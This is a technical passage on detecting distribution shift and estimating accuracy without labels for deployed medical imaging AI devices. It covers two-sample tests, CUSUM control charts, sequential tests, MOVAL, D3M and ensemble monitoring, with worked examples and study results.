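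Both monitors used a reference set from the same hospital as the stream they monitored. With a reference set from elsewhere, differences in the machines and patients recorded in the headers could set off a lasting alarm on the first day. A local reference set avoids this, but the hospital or manufacturer must then measure the device's accuracy on it, which requires task labels from Q. Merkow and colleagues obtained surrogate labels by having a language model extract the findings from radiologists' reports. They also showed that MMC+ returns to its normal range after a lasting change if the hospital replaces the old reference set with a recent one. Before the hospital does so, somebody has to check that the device still works on the recent cases, which also requires labels.

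## How many images a test needs, and how often it can be run

The time a manufacturer needs to collect enough photographs to run C2ST at a new clinic depends on what has changed. For the shifts in the retinal experiment by Koch and colleagues, collection at a busy clinic would take between two days and well over a year.

### The retinal experiment

The researchers began with 186,266 photographs of 44,135 patients in California, supplied by the company EyePACS. They kept only the photographs with a disease grade, a quality rating of at least "adequate", and a record of the patient's sex and self-reported ethnicity. This left 130,486 photographs of 31,805 patients, about four per patient. They used 78,126 photographs to train their grading network, 26,210 to choose its final version and 26,150 to test it.

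A change in patients could matter because the network's sensitivity differed between groups. It caught 66% of the photographs with referable disease overall, but 79% among Indian patients, 54% among White patients and 50% among Native American patients. The Native American figure is uncertain because only 261 test photographs came from that group, and only about 37 of those showed referable disease if it was as common there as in the whole test set (14%). The figure for White patients is based on 2,977 photographs, so large differences between groups probably exist. At a clinic with mostly White patients, this network would miss more disease than its overall sensitivity suggests.

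To simulate a shift, the researchers left P unchanged and restricted Q to one subgroup: women, patients of one ethnicity, patients with other conditions such as cataract, or photographs of merely adequate quality. They also tried a change that outlier detection might catch, using 7,767 photographs that assessors had judged too poor to interpret, a kind that P did not contain. They set the false alarm rate at 5%, and the tests raised alarms about 5% of the time when both samples were drawn from P.

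The table gives the results for C2ST. The test needs the listed number of images from each of P and Q, but the manufacturer already has the images from P, so only those from Q take time to collect. The last column assumes a clinic that screens 20 patients a day and takes four photographs of each, for a total of 80 a day.

| Photographs in Q | Training images | Test images | Detection rate | Working days to collect |
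|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too poor to interpret | 100 | 50 | 100% | 2 |
| Only patients with other conditions | 500 | 100 | 100% | 8 |
| Only adequate quality | 500 | 500 | 100% | 13 |
| Only Latin American patients | 2,000 | 500 | Close to 100% | 31 |
| Only women | 30,000 | 500 | 79% | 381 |

Latin American patients made up about 70% of the reference set, P, so a clinic that saw only Latin American patients would still resemble it. Shifts to White, African or Asian patients were easier to detect, and C2ST detected them every time with between 100 and 500 training photographs. The shift in patients' sex may have been so hard to detect because human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph.

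MUKS needs no training images from the clinic. It matched C2ST at detecting the shift to patients with other conditions using 100 test photographs, which the imaginary clinic collects in just over a day. It detected the uninterpretable photographs with 50, but failed to detect the shifts to women and to Latin American patients. A manufacturer could therefore use MUKS in the first days at a clinic and add C2ST once enough photographs have arrived.

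The shift that took 381 days to detect would have done little harm, because the grading network caught 66% of referable disease in women and 66% in men. A manufacturer cannot count on this, though, because another device might perform differently in women and men, and nothing in the experiment suggests that subtle shifts are generally harmless.

### Weaker shifts, smaller images and smaller networks

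All the shifts in the table are complete: every photograph in Q belongs to the new subgroup. In practice a clinic is more likely to see a somewhat larger share of such patients. Suppose a fraction ε of the clinic's photographs come from a new subgroup S and the rest resemble P, so that

Q = (1 − ε)P + εS

The difference in average logits, which C2ST measures, is then

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = ε(E_P[f] − E_S[f])

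A shift one tenth as strong produces one tenth the difference. Detecting it equally often takes about 100 times as many test images, because the random error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. Training also becomes harder, because most images marked Q look just like those marked P.

Koch and colleagues tested weaker shifts by making lower-quality photographs 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to enter Q. If these were the "adequate" photographs, which made up 40% of the collection, their share in Q would rise to about 77%, 87% and 99%. Detection rates fell as the shift became weaker, and fell more for MMDD and MUKS than for C2ST. Even the weakest shift would nearly double the share of lower-quality photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the tests would detect a rise from 40% to 45% in a clinic.

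C2ST's detection rate also depends on the size of the images and of the network. With 1,000 training and 100 test photographs, C2ST detected the shift to adequate quality 81% of the time. Shrinking the images to 96 × 96 pixels lowered the rate to 45%. At full resolution, a smaller standard network of 18 layers detected the shift 74% of the time, and a network of only four convolutional layers detected it 6% of the time, about the same as the false alarm rate. Increasing the test set to 500 photographs raised the four-layer network's rate only to 18%. A manufacturer that uses a very small domain classifier to save computing power may therefore have a monitor that rarely detects a shift.

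The experiment was also limited to photographs from one collection, and image quality was the only aspect of acquisition it varied. The researchers say the grading network was unsuitable for clinical use. This affects the results for MUKS, which uses that network's scores, but not those for C2ST or MMDD. The researchers recommend a further trial on shifts that a manufacturer has encountered with a device on the market.

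### How quickly images arrive

Many devices process far fewer than 80 images a day. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 17 image-processing algorithms run at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. At one scan per run, collecting a test set of 500 scans would take half a day for an algorithm that measures body composition, which runs 8,158 times a week. It would take about eight weeks for the median algorithm, which runs 59 times a week, and more than three years for the least used, which runs 3 times a week.

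For rarely used algorithms, a count of how often they run may be the most useful monitor. The Mayo team noticed that the weekly count for one brain-imaging algorithm had dropped to zero. Somebody had changed the description attached to the scans, so the system had stopped sending them to the algorithm. A two-sample test could not have detected this because there were no new images to compare.

The working days in the table are also too few if photographs of the same patient resemble one another, as they usually do. The tests assume that every photograph is independent of the others. Four photographs of one patient show the same disease and the same lens opacities, often through the same camera on the same day. If a clinic takes k photographs of each patient, and the scores of two photographs of the same patient have a correlation of ρ, then m photographs contain about as much information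 about the average score as

m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four photographs per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 photographs are worth 400.

The dependence also causes false alarms. A permutation test that shuffles individual photographs breaks up each patient's set, so it underestimates how much the clinic's average varies by chance. In this example, if the reference set has only one photograph per patient, the false alarm rate is more than double the intended 5%. The retinal experiment could not have revealed this problem because its random samples contained few photographs of the same patient, whereas 500 consecutive photographs from a clinic come from only about 125 patients.

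A manufacturer can avoid this by keeping each patient's photographs together when shuffling, or by using only one photograph per patient. With one photograph per patient, collecting 1,000 takes 50 working days instead of 13, and collecting 30,500 takes about six years. Patients who return for another screening can also appear in two batches. Dolin and colleagues assume independence within each period but not between periods, so a permutation test on two batches that share many patients would need further correction.

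### Chest X-rays before and during the pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a naturally occurring shift using 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their network checked each X-ray for 14 abnormalities. To monitor it, they combined an autoencoder's code for each X-ray with the network's 14 outputs, then used MMD to compare the combined data from two periods.

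Each comparison used 500 X-rays from one 30-day period and 500 from another. A 30-day gap between the periods helped keep the same patient from appearing in both. Early in the pandemic, when fewer people came to hospital, the researchers lengthened the periods to collect 500 X-rays. A monitor in use would have been delayed in the same way when a warning was most urgent.

The test detected, after a delay, both the change when COVID-19 arrived and the change when the first wave ended. Meanwhile, the average AUROC over the 14 abnormalities stayed fairly stable. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect changes in the data.

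However, the average may have hidden losses for particular abnormalities. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospitals, their averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while results for single abnormalities changed more. Merkow and colleagues found that a network became much worse at detecting enlarged hearts at Massachusetts General Hospital during the same pandemic. The Canadian labels were also surrogates that a program had extracted from radiology reports.

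The second alarm probably occurred because both periods in each comparison moved forward through time. Once both periods fell within the pandemic, a return towards normal counted as a new change. A moving reference like this detects sudden events well, but it can miss a slow drift because any two neighbouring periods look alike.

The researchers also tested how sample size affects detection by replacing part of the target sample with X-rays of men. With 500 X-rays in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half of the target sample. With 4,000 in each, it fell below 0.05 once they replaced 40%. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one would need months. Kore and colleagues point out that small hospitals may have to choose between frequent tests and sensitive ones.

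Sensitivity also depended on which patients became more common. With 4,000 X-rays, replacing 5% of the target sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but with patients over 65 it took 30%. Younger patients were rare at these hospitals, so adding a few changed their share a lot. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because an increase in inpatients, the most common type of patient, was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients. The researchers worry that a monitor could protect some groups of patients better than others.

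*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) covered more patients, 143,049 at seven Toronto hospitals, but used health records instead of images. Its network predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The shift detector, fitted on 10,000 patients, compared the network's outputs before and after a change. The researchers found no shift when they treated the pandemic period as a single group, but when they tested daily on the preceding 14 days of data, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. More data can therefore make a test less sensitive if much of it comes from a time when the change was absent.

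A few hundred images can be enough to detect changes that affect every image. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness, and compared 200 altered images with 200 from a reference set. Across two networks, a test on the networks' internal image features raised an alarm in 97% of the comparisons, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%. Harmless changes also set off the feature test more easily. When the researchers altered the features without changing any output, it raised an alarm every time.

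Measuring a false alarm rate also takes many repetitions. In sets of 30 comparisons without alteration, Badea and colleagues counted one or two false alarms. Two in 30 is close to the intended 5%, but it is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 22%.

### Repeated testing

If nothing has changed, a manufacturer that runs 52 independent weekly tests in a year at a 5% false alarm rate has a probability of

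1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

of at least one false alarm, and should expect 2.6 of them. If it monitors 100 hospitals this way, it will have about 260 false alarms a year to investigate.

The Bonferroni correction, which MUKS already uses for its several classes, would divide the 5% by 52, so an alarm would require a p-value of about 0.00096 or less. Badea and colleagues shuffled their images 999 times in their permutation test, which makes 0.001 the smallest possible p-value. A monitor with their settings and this correction would never raise an alarm, so the manufacturer would have to use more shuffles per test.

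The stricter level would also make the test less sensitive. If the test statistic follows a normal distribution, a test that detects a certain shift 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only about 30% of the time at the stricter level. Getting back to 80% would take more than twice as many images. The loss is less serious for a lasting shift, because later weekly tests can still detect it. At 30% per test, the first alarm comes after three or four weeks on average.

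Weekly tests are seldom independent in practice. If the manufacturer uses the same reference sample all year, an unrepresentative sample will distort every test. Tests are also dependent when the periods they cover overlap. A daily test on the preceding 14 days shares 13 of them with the previous day's test, so false alarms tend to come in runs. The 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year assumes independent tests, so the manufacturer has to estimate the actual chance by simulation.

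### Control charts

Factories have long had the same problem, since they check the same product every hour and cannot stop the line for every chance fluctuation. They use control charts, which plot one number per period along with limits for its normal range. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend these charts for medical AI because hospitals already use them in other quality checks. The plotted number can be the share of patients the device flags or the result of a two-sample comparison. For example, *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) charts the MMD between the data used to develop a COVID-19 test and later recordings.

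The simplest chart raises an alarm when a single value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. It is good for sudden, large changes but slow for small, lasting ones. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, half of them at the FDA, write it as two running totals:

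S_hi(i) = max(0, S_hi(i − 1) + xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

S_lo(i) = max(0, S_lo(i − 1) + μ₀ − K − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the value in period i and μ₀ is the normal mean. K is an allowance subtracted in every period so that ordinary fluctuations don't add up. The first total grows when values are too high and the second when they are too low, and neither can fall below zero. The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds a limit, H. K and H are usually multiples of the normal standard deviation σ (K = kσ and H = hσ), commonly with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

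Suppose a device screens 400 patients a week and normally flags 20% of them, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then K is 1 point and H is 8. A week at 23% adds 2 points to the upper total, and a week at 20% subtracts 1. If the true rate rises to 22%, the total grows by about 1 point a week and exceeds H after about eight weeks. A chart with limits at three standard deviations would signal only after a week above 26%, which would take 44 weeks on average at the same true rate.

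Users of CUSUM choose an average run length, the average number of periods before a false alarm, instead of a false alarm rate per test. For normally distributed values, k = 0.5 and h = 4 give a false alarm about every 168 weeks, compared with every 20 weeks for a weekly test at the 5% level. Raising h to 5 extends the interval to about 465 weeks, and the chart then takes about ten weeks to detect the rise to 22%.

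Prathapan and colleagues measured this trade-off by simulating a performance measure that falls from 0.86 to 0.83, with a daily standard deviation of 0.05:

| h | k | Average delay before detection (days) | Average time between false alarms (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 404 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37.2 | 1,251 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 184 | 8,197 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 424 | 62,519 |

The delays are long partly because the allowance, K, was large. With k = 0.6, K is 0.03, equal to the whole drop, so after the change the total has no upward trend and reaches the limit only through chance fluctuations. The usual advice is to set K to half the change one wants to detect, which here would mean k = 0.3. This would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

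They also tested CUSUM on cancer-free mammograms, with 100 examinations a day, one per patient. After 60 days they applied a noise filter, which raised a cancer detector's specificity from 0.837 to 0.876. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart detected the change after about four days on average, and false alarms were about 990 days apart. Each of the 1,000 simulated runs used 12,000 examinations from the same pool of 12,800, so this estimate is less certain than one from 1,000 independent runs would be. Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a tool that calculates settings from the false alarm rate a user will accept, then estimates the delay before detection.

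### The baseline a chart needs

CUSUM assumes that the normal mean and standard deviation are known. In practice they have to be estimated from a period in which nothing important changed, and any error in the mean is added to the total every week. With 20 weeks of data, the typical error in the mean is σ/√20, or 0.22σ. In the screening example this is 0.45 points, almost half of the allowance K. Depending on its direction, the error either makes false alarms much more common or delays detection.

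Seasonal variation means the baseline must be even longer. If pneumonia is more common in winter, a chart based on summer data will raise an alarm every winter. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected value for each period and charting only the difference between the observed and expected values. The manufacturer needs at least a full year of data to estimate a yearly pattern.

Some methods compare each value with the average of all values so far, so they need no separate baseline and monitoring can begin at once. But a slow drift also shifts the average, which partly hides the drift. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that this approach is the most common in the literature on concept drift, and that researchers in that field give little attention to how much the values normally vary.

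A chart whose baseline comes from the clinic itself also cannot detect a difference from the validation sites that has been present since the first day. So a manufacturer has good reason to run a two-sample test against the original reference set first, and to start the chart only after investigating any difference.

Charts can also be updated one patient at a time. In the original form of CUSUM, as *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains, each new observation adds the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihood after a specified change to its likelihood before. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a version of this method for two commercial chest X-ray tools in Britain's National Health Service. From baseline cases, they estimated the probability p that a tool would report a given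 finding for a patient of a certain age and sex. They set the chart to detect a doubling of the odds. A reported finding adds log(2/(1 + p)), and its absence adds log(1/(1 + p)), which is negative. For a patient with p = 0.1, these values are about 0.60 and −0.10.

For each chart, the researchers simulated 5,000 runs without any change and set the limit so that about 5% of them would raise an alarm. Four findings, three from one tool and one from the other, set off alarms. These may be chance results, because the researchers used a separate chart for every finding and direction and did not correct for the number of charts. At a 5% rate, twenty charts would produce one false alarm on average.

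The researchers could draw these charts for only one of their two sites, which supplied 898 X-rays. At the other, the monitoring platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract it too late. A manufacturer that needs a year of baseline data has to arrange to store it before monitoring begins.

### Sequential tests

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. Some sequential tests limit the probability of ever raising one, however often the manufacturer checks the results. Dolin and colleagues suggest looking at the data sequentially as one way to cope with the large samples that complex inputs require.

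One such test works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and repeatedly takes one new photograph from the clinic and one unused photograph from the reference set. A domain classifier guesses which is which. A right guess multiplies the score by 1.2, and a wrong one by 0.8. If P = Q, right and wrong guesses are equally likely, so the expected score stays at 1. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. If the clinic does differ and the classifier is right 60% of the time, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

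0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 = 0.020

per pair, and the score reaches 20 after about 150 pairs. The classifier can learn from each pair after guessing, so the manufacturer doesn't have to set aside a separate training set. Nor does it need a baseline period at the clinic, since the comparison is with P.

This guarantee makes the test slower to detect a shift that begins late. While nothing changes, about half the guesses are wrong and the score tends to shrink. After 1,000 pairs without a shift, the classifier from the example would need about another 1,000 with the shift just to bring the score back to 1. Restarting the test every month would solve this, but each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. False alarms also accumulate when a manufacturer monitors many hospitals, subgroups and measures, so Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that limit the share of alarms that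 are false. The test also uses up reference photographs. A single clinic that sees 20 patients a day and takes one photograph of each would need about 5,200 reference photographs a year.

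## Estimating accuracy when no labels arrive

Two-sample tests and control charts can show that a clinic's cases have changed, but measuring the device's accuracy there directly requires task labels from Q. Several methods instead estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases, each relying on an assumption about how P and Q are related. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) treats such assumptions as unavoidable, because performance can be estimated without labels only under additional constraints.

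### Reweighting the validation results

The manufacturer already knows which validation photographs the device graded correctly. If some kinds of photograph are more common in the clinic, it can give those kinds more weight. This is importance weighting:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, with w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the device graded validation photograph i correctly and 0 otherwise. The weight w(x) is the frequency of photographs like x in the clinic divided by their frequency in P.

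Suppose 80% of the validation photographs came from new cameras, where the device was right 90% of the time, and 20% came from older cameras, where it was right 70% of the time. Its overall validation accuracy was 86%. In a clinic where older cameras take 70% of the photographs, each validation photograph from an older camera gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each one from a new camera gets 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. With these weights, the device's estimated accuracy at the clinic is 76%.

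If nobody has recorded the camera, the manufacturer has to estimate the weights from the images, and can use the domain classifier from C2ST to do so. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of photographs from P and Q and its probabilities are accurate, the weight of a photograph with logit f is e⁻ᶠ.

Importance weighting is suited to changes in the mix of patient subgroups. It fails when the clinic's photographs are unlike any in the validation set, because there are no relevant validation results to reweight. It is also imprecise for rare groups, such as the Native American patients in the 2024 retinal study.

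The method also assumes that P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X), which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as the common assumption of performance estimation methods.

### Using the device's confidence

Confidence-based estimation needs less from the clinic, because it uses only the device's scores. The confidence of an answer is usually the score of the class the device chose. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the device is right, so that 90% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.90 are correct. The average confidence of m answers is then their expected accuracy:

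estimated accuracy = (1/m) Σ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the confidence of answer i. The table shows five hypothetical answers from a tool that only distinguishes referable retinopathy from everything else. The tool's scores are calibrated on P, but a clinic then replaces its camera with a worse one.

| Photograph | Device's answer | Confidence | Chance that the answer is right, old camera | Chance that the answer is right, new camera |
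|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Referable | 0.95 | 95% | 80% |
| B | Not referable | 0.90 | 90% | 75% |
| C | Not referable | 0.85 | 85% | 65% |
| D | Referable | 0.70 | 70% | 55% |
| E | Not referable | 0.60 | 60% | 50% |
| Average | | 0.80 | 80% | 65% |

The estimate of 80% is correct for the old camera. With the new camera, the device gives the same five scores, so the estimate stays at 80%, but the expected accuracy falls to 65%. The estimate depends on the assumption that confidence and correctness have the same relationship in Q as in P.

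The same scores give an estimate of sensitivity. The probabilities that the five photographs show referable disease are 0.95, 0.10, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.40, so the expected number of diseased eyes is 2.30. The device flagged A and D, which account for 0.95 + 0.70 = 1.65 of that expected number. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 1.65/2.30, or 72%.

Neural networks are usually overconfident, so the manufacturer must first calibrate them on labelled validation photographs. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The manufacturer chooses the T at which average confidence equals accuracy on the validation set. Another method, average thresholded confidence, uses a cut-off instead. If the device was right on 90% of the validation photographs, the manufacturer sets the cut-off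 at the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. If 82% of a clinic's photographs exceed it, the estimated accuracy there is 82%.

When calibration fails, the accuracy estimate is usually too high, which is the more dangerous error. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), which studies radar, not medicine, finds that methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate performance under distribution shift.

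Label shift also breaks calibration. Suppose the manufacturer calibrated its tool on photographs like Google's training set, 28.1% of which showed referable disease, and the tool gives a photograph a score of 0.60 for referable disease. In a population where 7.8% have the disease, the probability for the same photograph is about 0.25, because more of the eyes are healthy. If the manufacturer assumes pure label shift, it can estimate the new disease frequency with black box shift estimation and use it to correct the scores.

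### MOVAL: calibrating each class separately

Applying the same correction to every confidence score can fix the overall average while leaving the scores for each class wrong. Suppose a device answers "no disease" for 900 validation photographs, with an average confidence of 98%, and is right on 94% of them. It answers "severe" for the other 100, with an average confidence of 60%, and is right on 75%. Overall, its confidence is 2.1 points too high. Subtracting 2.1 points from every score corrects the overall average but further lowers the scores for "severe", which were already too low. At a clinic where half the answers are "severe", the estimated accuracy would be 76.9%, although the true accuracy would be 84.5%.

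*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MOVAL, an open-source tool that calibrates each class separately. For temperature scaling, it finds a temperature Tⱼ for each class j so that, among the validation cases the device assigned to j, the average confidence equals the share that were correct. MOVAL can also replace the highest score with other measures of confidence, such as entropy, which depends on how evenly the scores are spread across the classes. Its recommended version averages the calibrated probabilities from three such estimators.

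To set up MOVAL, the manufacturer needs the device's raw scores and the task labels for a validation set. About 60 cases per class were enough for stable results in a classification task. After that, the manufacturer needs only the fitted parameters and the scores from the clinic.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks, in 6,572 settings by their count. Two tasks used ordinary photographs of objects and animals. The other four were classifying skin lesions and outlining the heart, the prostate and brain lesions in MRI scans. Compared with the best existing methods, MOVAL reduced the average error in estimated accuracy by 36%, from 4.9 to 3.1 percentage points. For outlining, the researchers estimated the overlap between the device's outline and the expert's, on a scale from 0 to 100. MOVAL reduced the average error in that estimate from 7.1 to 3.4 points for two-dimensional images and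 from 16.1 to 7.7 for three-dimensional ones.

Most of the 449 shifts in the main experiments were artificial, such as added noise or changed contrast. Only 28 were real differences between institutions or scanners, and the results for these varied widely:

| Task | Real shift | Error of raw confidence (points) | Error of MOVAL (points) | Error of MOVAL on artificial shifts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
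| Skin lesions, accuracy | 7 outside collections | 20.8 | 3.9 | Not tested |
| Heart, overlap | 4 other sites | 15.9 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Prostate, overlap | 5 other collections | 18.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Brain lesions, overlap | 12 other scanners | 51.8 | 25.5 | 2.1 |

MOVAL's estimates for brain lesions were wrong by 25 points on average, which makes them of little use for deciding whether a device is still safe. A manufacturer that had tested MOVAL only on altered copies of its own scans would have expected an error of about 2 points. One of the single estimators had a smaller error, 16.8 points, on the same scanners, but the manufacturer couldn't have known which estimator to choose without labels from those scanners.

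MOVAL was also much less precise for sensitivity than for accuracy. Across the three classification tasks, the average error in estimated sensitivity fell from 19.4 to 15.8 points, although one task had 100 classes, which makes estimates for each class harder. If a manufacturer will tolerate a drop of at most five points, an estimate with that error can't show whether the device is within the limit.

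Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for acquisition shifts, in which the scanner, the imaging protocol or the site changes. They advise users to make sure that the labelling rules are the same in validation and use, and that the patients come from similar regions and have similar disease patterns. Class-wise calibration only partly reduces MOVAL's sensitivity to label shift. When the researchers tested a network on just the two classes rarest in training, class-wise calibration lowered the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

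They acknowledge that, in general, nobody can determine performance from unlabelled data without assumptions that connect confidence in P with correctness in Q. They treat very different estimates from different confidence measures as a sign of a more severe shift, and in that case recommend manual review or additional labels.

### D3M: how much could other plausible networks disagree?

Many slightly different networks can fit the same training photographs equally well. If they also agree on a clinic's photographs, the training data probably determine the answers there. If they disagree, some must be wrong, and the device's network could be one of them. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring), which uses this idea to raise an alarm but does not estimate accuracy. D3M has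 three stages: train, calibrate and deploy.

The manufacturer trains the device on labelled source data, using a special last layer. For each photograph, this layer gives every class a range of plausible raw scores, described by a mean and a spread, instead of a single score. The device's answer, ȳ, is the class with the highest average probability over these ranges.

In the calibration stage, the manufacturer takes a batch of m unlabelled source photographs that it held back from training. It draws K alternative sets of answers from the plausible scores and calculates how often each set differs from the device's own answers:

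disagreement of set k = (number of photographs for which ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ)/m

It records only the largest of the K rates, then repeats the process with many other batches. This gives a list of how large the maximum disagreement gets when nothing has changed.

In the deployment stage, the monitor does the same with a batch from the clinic. Suppose the batch has 50 photographs and three alternative sets differ from the device on 4, 6 and 9 of them. The maximum disagreement is 9/50, or 18%. If 90% of the source batches had a maximum below 14%, the monitor, set to a false alarm rate of 10%, raises an alarm.

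At the clinic, D3M needs the device, the list of past disagreement rates and the same settings as in calibration. It doesn't need the training photographs, because its last layer already summarizes what the training data left uncertain. Detectron, an earlier monitor based on disagreement, trains new networks during deployment. These networks must disagree with the device on the clinic's cases while still agreeing with it on the training cases, so the training data have to remain available. D3M avoids the resulting storage and privacy problems, but the manufacturer has to build D3M's last layer into the device, so a hospital can't add D3M to a finished product.

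Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy, with small batches and a false alarm rate of 10%. The table shows average detection rates, with the standard deviation over ten runs for D3M:

| Data from Q | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | C2ST, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% ± 19 | 25% ± 28 | 69% ± 33 | 82% | 98% |
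| A newly collected set of ordinary photographs | 40% ± 10 | 45% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 | 83% | 4% |
| Lymph node slides from another hospital | 89% ± 20 | 93% ± 5 | 99% ± 2 | 96% | 59% |

D3M did well on the slides, where the hospitals differed in staining and imaging. The heart disease results are much less dependable. With a standard deviation of 33 points, some runs must have detected the shift far more often than others. A manufacturer has only one finished device, so it can't average over ten. The researchers list this noise as a limitation and report that D3M needs careful tuning to work well.

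D3M's main advantage over a two-sample test is that it should ignore harmless changes. The researchers tested this on hospital records, using a network that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods afterwards. The network's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained the network on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the target data, performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

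The researchers also prove guarantees, but only for an idealised D3M with two classes, which searches all networks that fit the source data for the one that disagrees most. The real D3M only samples from its last layer. The idealised version's false alarm rate is at most slightly above the chosen level, even when the inputs have changed harmlessly. With enough cases, it also detects a harmful shift with high probability if the maximum disagreement is larger on Q than on P. If the maximum disagreement is no larger on Q, the detection rate for a harmful shift stays on the order of the false alarm rate, no matter how many cases the clinic supplies. Such undetectable shifts are less likely when the device is more accurate.

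In these proofs, a shift is "harmful" if some network that fits the source data well disagrees with the device more often on Q than on P. If the rule for labelling cases is the same in P and Q, and some network could represent that rule exactly, every shift that lowers accuracy is harmful in this sense. It doesn't follow that every harmful shift lowers accuracy. The proof of that claim requires disagreement to rise by more than twice the maximum difference between P and Q in the probability of any event, which is impossible because disagreement is itself an event and can't rise by more than that difference. An alarm therefore means that accuracy may have fallen, and the manufacturer still needs labels to find out whether it has.

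### The ensembled monitoring model: five networks that check a sixth

Confidence-based estimation and D3M use scores from inside the device, but a hospital often gets only the device's final answer. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor developed at Stanford University for this situation. The ensembled monitoring model (EMM) consists of five networks trained for the same task as the device, here detecting bleeding in the skull on CT scans. Each network answers yes or no for a scan, and the EMM reports the share of the five that agree with the device. The method assumes that the networks seldom make the same mistakes as the device.

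EMM runs without task labels but needs many beforehand. The researchers trained the networks on 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition, and found that the benefit of more data began to level off after about 10,000 scans. The competition's licence excludes commercial use, so a company selling such a monitor would need labelled scans from elsewhere.

They tested EMM on 2,919 scans from their own institution, using a commercial device cleared by the FDA:

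| Agreement with the device | Device right | Device wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The device was wrong about four times as often when at least one network disagreed, so disagreement is informative. But the device and all five networks were wrong together in 138 cases, almost a quarter of the device's errors. Judging by the counts, the device missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages in the sample, and all five networks also missed 117 of those. Most of the 138 shared errors involved very faint bleeding or something that looked like bleeding, such as a calcification. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

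The researchers then set thresholds for sending a scan back for closer review. If the device reported bleeding, EMM flagged the scan when no more than two networks agreed. If the device reported none, EMM flagged it only when all five disagreed. They compared the relative gain in accuracy with the share of scans flagged unnecessarily:

| Scans with bleeding | Gain when the device reports bleeding | Unnecessary flags | Gain when the device reports none | Unnecessary flags |
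|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

EMM is most useful for catching false positives where bleeding is rare. In the same setting, checking negative answers produces more unnecessary reviews than corrections. The estimated gains are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that radiologists are always right about the flagged scans. The researchers also chose the thresholds by looking at the device's accuracy at each level of agreement, so a hospital would need some labelled scans to set its own thresholds.

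To detect distribution shift, a hospital could track the average agreement over weeks or months, which Fang and colleagues suggest but did not test. A fall in agreement would be a reason to investigate, though the five networks may have become worse while the device has not. Steady agreement is weaker evidence that the device is still accurate, because a new scanner that hides small haemorrhages could mislead the device and all five networks in the same way. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), reports differences in the monitor's performance by gender, age and race.

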